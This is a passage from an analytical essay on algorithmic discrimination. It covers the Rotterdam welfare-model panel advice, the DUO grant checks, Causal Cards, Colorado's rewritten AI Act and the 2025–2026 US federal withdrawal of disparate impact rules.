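DUO is a hard case for the framework's first stage because none of its three criteria is among the named proxies. An official who only compared the two lists would have found nothing wrong. The institute also tells agencies to investigate other criteria when in doubt and to monitor the effects of their profiles, and the random samples would have exposed the problem with age and education at the second question. But the test only helps if someone runs it, and PwC found that the ministry and DUO had not used the 2021 version to build in checks, although it was available for the last part of the period.

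### A panel on welfare checks in Rotterdam

Algorithm Audit brings together a small panel to advise on a difficult case, and publishes the advice so that other organisations can use it as a precedent. It calls the results "algoprudence", by analogy with jurisprudence.

One panel considered a program that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine, to check whether they were receiving the right benefits. The program was trained on past cases with xgboost, a method that combines hundreds or thousands of decision trees. The city's audit office had warned that one of the program's inputs, low literacy, could lead to proxy discrimination.

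*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) came from a panel of five. Two members worked for the ombudsman's offices in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, two were academics in law, technology and governance, and one was the alderman responsible for finance and digitalisation in Tilburg. They met in Rotterdam on June 30, 2023, and all five approved the text two months later.

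Algorithm Audit asked the review panel which variables act as proxies for protected attributes, which are subjective or irrelevant, and whether experts or an algorithm should choose the criteria. The panel permitted 6 of the 17 variables.

| Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|
| Age | Postcode or neighbourhood |
| Missed appointments with the city | Sex or gender |
| Reminders to send in information | Low literacy |
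| Taking part in a programme towards work | Number of children |
| Living with a housemate or partner | ADHD |
| The cost-sharing rule, which lowers benefits in shared homes | Seeing a psychologist |
| | Assertiveness |
| | Professional appearance |
| | Sector of work experience |
| | Reason for an appointment |
| | Type of contact, such as phone or post |

The panel considered a rule against using traits that people cannot change, but found that it did not work. The rule would forbid using age, although cities have good reason to exempt people over pension age from these checks. It would allow using postcode, which people can in theory change, although they often have little choice about where they live.

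It therefore weighed the variables one at a time. Low literacy and postcode are proxies for origin. Officials cannot measure assertiveness objectively. Data on occupations soon go out of date because the labour market changes. But missing an appointment without notice has a reasonable connection with whether someone is cooperating with the city.

The panel's verdict on literacy depended on how the city would use the score. People who read poorly are more likely to make mistakes on a benefits form, so a city that wanted to offer help could have good reason to look for them. The panel ruled literacy out because it assumed that re-examination was a strict and stressful check. A list of permitted pathways would therefore have to specify the decision it applies to, since the same pathway from literacy to the score could be acceptable for an offer of help but not for an inspection.

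The panel also ruled out xgboost, because a city should be able to tell people that it selected them because of their age and living arrangements, not because a certain number of decision trees flagged them. The panel recommended changing the criteria regularly and always running some random checks, so that a group the city inspects often does not look riskier simply because inspectors find more of its mistakes.

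The advice is weak in that it approves variables rather than pathways. Suppose each missed appointment adds 10 points to a score, and 30% of people with low literacy have missed one because they misread the letter, compared with 10% of others. People with low literacy then score 2 points higher on average, although the program has no data on literacy. ADHD could affect the score in the same way. The panel's reasons suggest that it would object to this, but its list of variables allows it.

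### Would another panel give the same advice?

Panels are useful because their members can ask what a score is for, hear from people with experience of the checks and give reasons that others can dispute. Neither a formula nor a public survey does these things well. The Rotterdam advice is better reasoned than a survey result showing how many respondents call an input fair. Whether it deserves authority depends on who the members are, whether anyone has to listen to them and whether different members would give the same answers.

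Algorithm Audit chose the case, wrote the problem statement and assembled the panel. Rotterdam did not commission the work, which protected the members from pressure by the city, but all five members held posts in public bodies or universities. Algorithm Audit had consulted people subject to the program and groups that represent them, though this gave them less power than seats on the panel would have. The published text records no votes or dissents and includes a warning that individual members may not hold every view in it, so readers cannot tell which of the 17 decisions were close.

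Algorithm Audit acknowledges that its advice is not binding and offers it as guidance where the law and regulators have set no clear norms. The Dutch digitalisation minister received the advice on November 29, 2023, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Algoprudence* (2023). Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* shows that Rotterdam had not used the program since February 2022, so we cannot tell from this case whether a city would give up a useful variable because a panel objected. A modest remedy would be to let the agency decide but require it to publish its reasons whenever it departs from the advice.

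Comparing the panel with the human rights institute gives some evidence on agreement. Both treat postcode and language skills as proxies for ethnic origin, but they agree less about households. The institute names family composition as a known proxy, which fits the panel's rejection of the number of children but is harder to reconcile with the panel's approval of living arrangements and the cost-sharing rule. The two positions can still be consistent, because the institute would allow a proxy that passed its four questions, though a city that followed only the panel might never ask them.

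A direct test would be cheap. Algorithm Audit could give the same 17 variables and the same problem statement to several panels that did not confer. If two panels each permitted 6 variables at random, they would still agree on about 9 of the 17:

[(6/17)² + (11/17)²] × 17 ≈ 9.2

Agreement on 15 or 16 would suggest that the advice follows from the reasons, and agreement on 10 that it depends heavily on who took part.

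Even a unanimous panel could be wrong about the facts. DUO's staff presumably found it plausible that younger students cheat more, but the samples did not support this. A panel's approval of a variable such as age or missed appointments is best treated as permission to test it against random checks.

### Causal Cards

A list of approved variables also leaves out what its makers assumed about causes. Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a Causal Card to record these assumptions. They use the term "causal authority" for the weight an institution gives a causal explanation when using it to clear or blame a system, and they argue that this weight should match the evidence.

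Zanna and colleagues tested three procedures on American income data, and each produced a different diagram. An analyst who ran only the procedure called GES could truthfully report that it found no pathway from race to salary. The summary that reaches a manager may instead say "race does not affect salary", which the test does not support. Zanna and colleagues do not treat the three diagrams as equally credible, and their card for the example labels the overall claim "assumption-sensitive / unresolved".

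A card has six parts. DUO never wrote one, but the right-hand column shows what an honest card might have contained in 2012.

| Part of the card | Possible entry for DUO |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | The score decides whose files staff examine first. The claim is that it finds misuse without disadvantaging students by origin |
| Causal diagram | Origin may influence type of education and distance, which influence the score |
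| Assumptions and omissions | Nobody has tested the criteria. The diagram leaves out the choices staff make after the score |
| Stability | Unknown, because DUO has no random sample and no data on origin |
| Status of the claim | Unresolved |
| Response | Check students at random until a sample is available |

The last two rows are separate because Zanna and colleagues want the card to keep the strength of the evidence apart from the decision about what to do. They do not recommend waiting for certainty, since the agency may have to act while a claim is unresolved. When the possible harm is serious, doubt can be a reason for more caution, as in the last row.

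They have not tested whether officials would understand the cards or change a decision because of one. They also have no general rule for which alternative diagrams are plausible enough to include, so an agency could leave out inconvenient ones. They warn that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want approval and stress it when they want to delay a remedy. An agency that filled in its own card would be tempted to do both, which is a reason to let outsiders see the card and respond.

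### Recording the policy and drawing the diagram together

A Causal Card mainly covers evidence, although it has room for disputes about which pathways are acceptable. A separate policy card could record the decision, listing each input as an acceptable mediator or a forbidden proxy, with the reason, the date, the person responsible and a version number. If DUO had kept such a card and reclassified distance after the 2014 sample, a student visited in 2013 could have seen which version applied and what had changed since.

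Software can already use such a classification. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, designed a method for organisations that train a model together without pooling their records, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau. A policy divides the inputs into permitted mediators, forbidden proxies and inputs that the protected attribute does not influence. The program flags an input for reviewers if a blurred version of the attribute makes that input easier to predict. People make the final classification, and Wasif and colleagues say their contribution is enforcing a declared policy, not deciding it.

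In tests on credit, healthcare and criminal justice data, the method had up to 98% fewer decisions flip than other methods when the protected attribute changed. But "permitted" has an unusual meaning here, because the program changes a person's mediators to fit the other group and penalises the model if its prediction changes. This also discourages influence through permitted mediators, which path-specific fairness would allow. Two organisations could therefore sign the same card and expect different models, unless the card also stated how a permitted mediator may affect the decision.

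Neither kind of card helps if the diagram omits an important pathway. Building the diagram with the people whom the decisions affect can reduce that risk. Zanna and colleagues argue that these people may know about discrimination and informal practices that seldom appear in administrative records. Students could have told DUO that living with an aunt near one's parents is legal and common in some families. An analyst could then have added an arrow from family custom to registration at a relative's address, and asked whether staff should treat that registration as suspicious.

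Participants' knowledge of how things work does not settle which pathways to permit, and they may disagree on both questions. Zanna and colleagues want institutions to have a process for hearing and evaluating objections from affected groups, though they accept that an objection need not determine the diagram. DUO had no working process of this kind, and PwC found that the ministry and DUO had not dealt adequately with warnings about possible bias that surfaced between 2010 and 2022. The ministry and DUO began talking to students they had checked only after the news reports of 2023.

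## Colorado's AI Act and the withdrawal of federal disparate impact rules

DUO used its criteria for 11 years without checking whom they affected. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required companies to check their automated systems for discrimination, but the legislature repealed those requirements in May 2026, before they took effect. Meanwhile, federal agencies were withdrawing the rules they had used against disparate impact.

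The 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on a protected attribute. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from this discrimination. The act also required risk management and impact assessments, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog.

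The act covered only "unlawful" impact, so existing discrimination law still determined which pathways a system could use. The act added a duty to look for problems. In the hiring example, the firm would in practice have had to discover the gap in its hiring rates and ask whether it could justify the diploma rule before anyone sued.

### xAI's lawsuit and the rewritten act

The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the act. It made six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection, and argued that developing an AI model is a form of expression. The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, objecting that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

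Cole's *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* reports that Colorado's attorney general had agreed with xAI to suspend enforcement, and that the judge approved the agreement within hours. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) describes the pause as a temporary restraining order. If the pause came from an agreement, as Cole reports, it does not show which side would have won.

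Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and public services. A company must tell people that it uses an automated system that materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it. On request, it must give the types and sources of personal data used, but it can withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to override the decision and may not simply defer to the system.

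Suppose the firm's program rejects an applicant from group B because its records show no diploma. If the records are wrong, the new rights could get her the job. If they are right, a reviewer who follows the firm's rule will probably reject her again. The act lets her examine the decision about her, but the firm does not have to tell her the two groups' hiring rates, and finding a disparate impact requires comparing many decisions.

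The act keeps Colorado's existing discrimination laws. For state claims, it also settles part of what Derek Mobley is asking a federal court to decide about Workday. Developers and the companies that use their systems can both be liable, in proportion to their fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Insurers subject to SB 21-169 count as complying with the new act in their insurance business. Colorado will therefore still require insurers to look for racial discrimination in their models, but the new act does not require employers or lenders to do the same.

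Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### How federal agencies withdrew

On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which called for ending disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (HUD, 2026). Later that year, the EEOC decided to close its disparate impact investigations, according to Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*.

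In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Education Department followed in July 2026. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the department will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the harm is intentional.

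In January 2026, HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave questions of disparate impact liability to the courts. It had adopted the regulations in 2013 and narrowed them in 2020, but a federal court blocked the narrower version, and HUD restored the original in 2023. A landlord or mortgage lender could reasonably expect the next administration to change the rules again.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on April 22, 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the rule, most of them opposing it, and adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21. By then the bureau was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's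 *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate impact cases. It argued that such cases exceeded its authority and effectively made companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC moved more slowly to withdraw its 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule and the standards for validating a test. It planned final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the withdrawal was still under White House review in October. The federal government's personnel office had already dropped the guidelines from its own hiring rules in July.

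On October 28 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In that guidance, the EEOC had cautioned employers about the pathway from race through policing to a person's record, which also matters in bail decisions.

### The Justice Department's new reading of business necessity

The agencies' fullest legal argument is Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department issued on June 9 at the request of the EEOC's chair. It concludes that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional. To make the statute constitutional, the office would read each of the three burden-shifting steps in the employer's favour:

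1. The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and outside factors did not.
2. The employer needs to show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are presumptively job related.
3. The plaintiff must prove that an alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

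The firm with 100 trial workers, whose results for diplomas were inconclusive, would lose under the 1991 Act as courts have usually understood it. It would win under the office's reading, because the office presumes that a diploma is job related and the results don't make that implausible. Under the same reading, an applicant who proposed a short work trial instead would also lose if the firm could reasonably argue that trials cost more.

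This reading is hard to reconcile with the history of the statute. Even *Wards Cove* required a practice to serve the employer's goals in a significant way, and Congress passed the 1991 Act partly to undo that decision. The Act's statement of purpose refers to business necessity as the Supreme Court had defined it in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. It would be odd for Congress to have adopted a test easier for employers than the one it was rejecting. A high school graduation requirement is also what the Court struck down in *Griggs*.

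A more recent precedent supports the office. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court reinterpreted a voting rights law that Congress had amended to forbid discriminatory results. The Court held that the law imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office argues that Title VII should be interpreted the same way. It points out that Duke Power's history of segregated jobs made its motives suspect, even though the lower courts found no intent to discriminate.

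### What the agencies cannot remove

An agency can stop bringing cases and withdraw its own regulations, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Employers can still lose disparate impact cases. The law firm Crowell & Moring told them that the Justice Department's opinion "does not have the force and effect of law".

| Area | Federal action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Withdrawal of the 1978 guidelines, under review in October 2026 | Private claims under the 1991 Act |
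| Housing and mortgages | Repeal of HUD's regulations, proposed in January 2026 | Private claims, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Inclusive Communities* |
| Other credit | Final rule, in force since July 21, 2026 | Uncertain, because courts may read the statute differently |
| Programmes with federal money | Justice and education departments' rules rescinded | Claims of intentional discrimination |

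The withdrawal matters most in the last row. The ban on disparate impact in federally funded programmes came from agencies' regulations, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce them. Once an agency rescinds its regulation, a parent who objects to a school's placement software has no disparate impact claim against the school under Title VI.

Disparate impact claims about age discrimination at work rest on a 2005 Supreme Court decision. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion did not address these claims, because the Constitution restricts the use of age less strictly than the use of race. The opinion therefore gives Workday little help against the age claim in *Mobley*.

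States can also enforce their own laws. Massachusetts settled with Earnest over college default rates three months after the executive order. New Jersey adopted its own disparate impact rules in December 2025, and 14 state attorneys general have issued guidance on the subject. Starting in July 2027, Colorado will require employers to report the make-up of their workforce even if the federal government stops collecting the figures, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

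### Which pathways are open when only intent counts

If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, it permits every indirect and spurious pathway unless someone chose a proxy in order to discriminate. In Plečko and Bareinboim's notation, the business necessity set becomes (0, 1, 1). Such a law also doesn't limit how much influence the permitted pathways have, so a lender could give a college's default rate far more weight than repayment records support.

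The table applies both rules to the hiring firm. The last column follows the Office of Legal Counsel's view of what counts as intent.

| What the firm does | If impact counts | If only intent counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts 5 points from everyone in group B | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Requires a diploma without testing whether it matters | Forbidden unless the firm can justify it | Permitted |
| Screens by district to keep group B out | Forbidden | Forbidden, if an applicant can prove the motive |
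| Uses a model that learned to mark down the east of the city | Forbidden unless the firm can justify it | Permitted |
| Drops the diploma rule before anyone applies, to reduce the racial gap | Probably permitted | Forbidden |

The model in the fourth row learned a penalty that the firm's staff had once imposed deliberately. The staff's penalty was intentional discrimination, but the model's penalty is lawful under an intent-only rule if nobody wanted it. On Judge Lin's reasoning in *Mobley*, it would be lawful even if the firm knew about it.

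The office would keep disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden motives. That makes some sense for an employer like Duke Power, whose managers chose each requirement and could have hidden their reasons. It is much less useful for a statistical model, which can create a racial gap even when no one has a hidden motive.

The last row comes from the office's statement that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. This goes further than *Ricci*, and it would also put a lender at legal risk for picking the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models. Closing an indirect pathway because of its racial effect would count as intentional discrimination, even though a company could leave the pathway open out of indifference.

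### Does disparate impact liability make firms decide by race?

The main argument for ending this liability is that it gives employers an incentive to choose people by race. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the firm, which hires 520 from group A and 400 from group B. Under the four-fifths rule, hiring 416 from group B would be enough to avoid suspicion. The firm could try to validate its diploma requirement. If it uses a criterion-related study to do this, the 1978 guidelines list 34 items of documentation as essential. It would be cheaper to quietly hire 16 more people from group B because of their race.

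The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers are always under this pressure. It argues that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not push employers to do so either. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' exam.

But New Haven lost that case, and Title VII already forbids an employer to hire 16 people because of their race. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* describes a similar response from former EEOC leaders, who argue that the Supreme Court has enforced the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact together for years. They also criticise the office for relying on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and for ignoring how the majority reconciled the two bans.

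The office replies that the city's mistake proves the pressure is real even when the employer would not have been liable. That is fair, but one case cannot show how common the problem is. The opinion gives no figures on how often employers respond to the threat of a lawsuit by choosing people by race and how often by finding a better test.

Opponents of disparate impact also argue that agencies have exceeded the statutes. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, and the credit statute does not mention it explicitly. The argument is weaker in employment, because Congress wrote the three-step test into law in 1991. An agency that objects to the test would have to persuade Congress or the courts to change it.

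The case for keeping the liability is that without it, nobody has to test whether a barrier serves any purpose. DUO, for example, used untested criteria, two of which proved weak. No investigation found that DUO intended to disadvantage students with a migration background, so a rule against intentional discrimination alone would probably have left its criteria in place. Useless requirements also make employers miss out on good workers, but an employer that never hires people without diplomas will not find out how well they would have done.

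Testing also requires data, and in July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that large employers have filed since 1966. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) quotes the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying that the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination". Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups said that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they cannot prove that a hiring program has a disparate impact, but they can help investigators decide where to look.

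For automated systems, it seems better on balance to keep the duty to justify a gap. The complaint about costly validation studies has less force when a company already compares its model's predictions with results to build it. The worry about race-conscious choices is harder to answer, because a company searching for a less discriminatory model has to look at results by race. Congress or the courts could address this by clarifying that a company may compare models this way before using one, as long as the chosen model applies the same formula to every applicant.

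### Who decides when no public body does

If no public body rules on a pathway, the decision falls to the company that builds or buys the system, and often nobody there makes it deliberately. An engineer includes the available columns, and training determines how much each one matters. A vendor like Workday may make that decision for thousands of employers, including some that would have objected if they had known.

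Private lawsuits can still overturn such choices, but only after someone has been harmed and can afford to prove it. The EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints from workers each year, but a rejected applicant who challenges a neutral rule now has to find a lawyer, obtain the employer's data and pay an expert without the help of an EEOC investigation. Some applicants will learn from Colorado's new notices that a program was involved, but not how it treats their group.

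A cautious company might keep testing its systems because it still faces private suits and state laws, and because a later administration could restore the federal rules. But if it finds a racial gap and changes the model to reduce it, the current administration may regard the change as intentional discrimination. The company can avoid that risk by never measuring the gap, which leaves the engineer's first choice of inputs in place.
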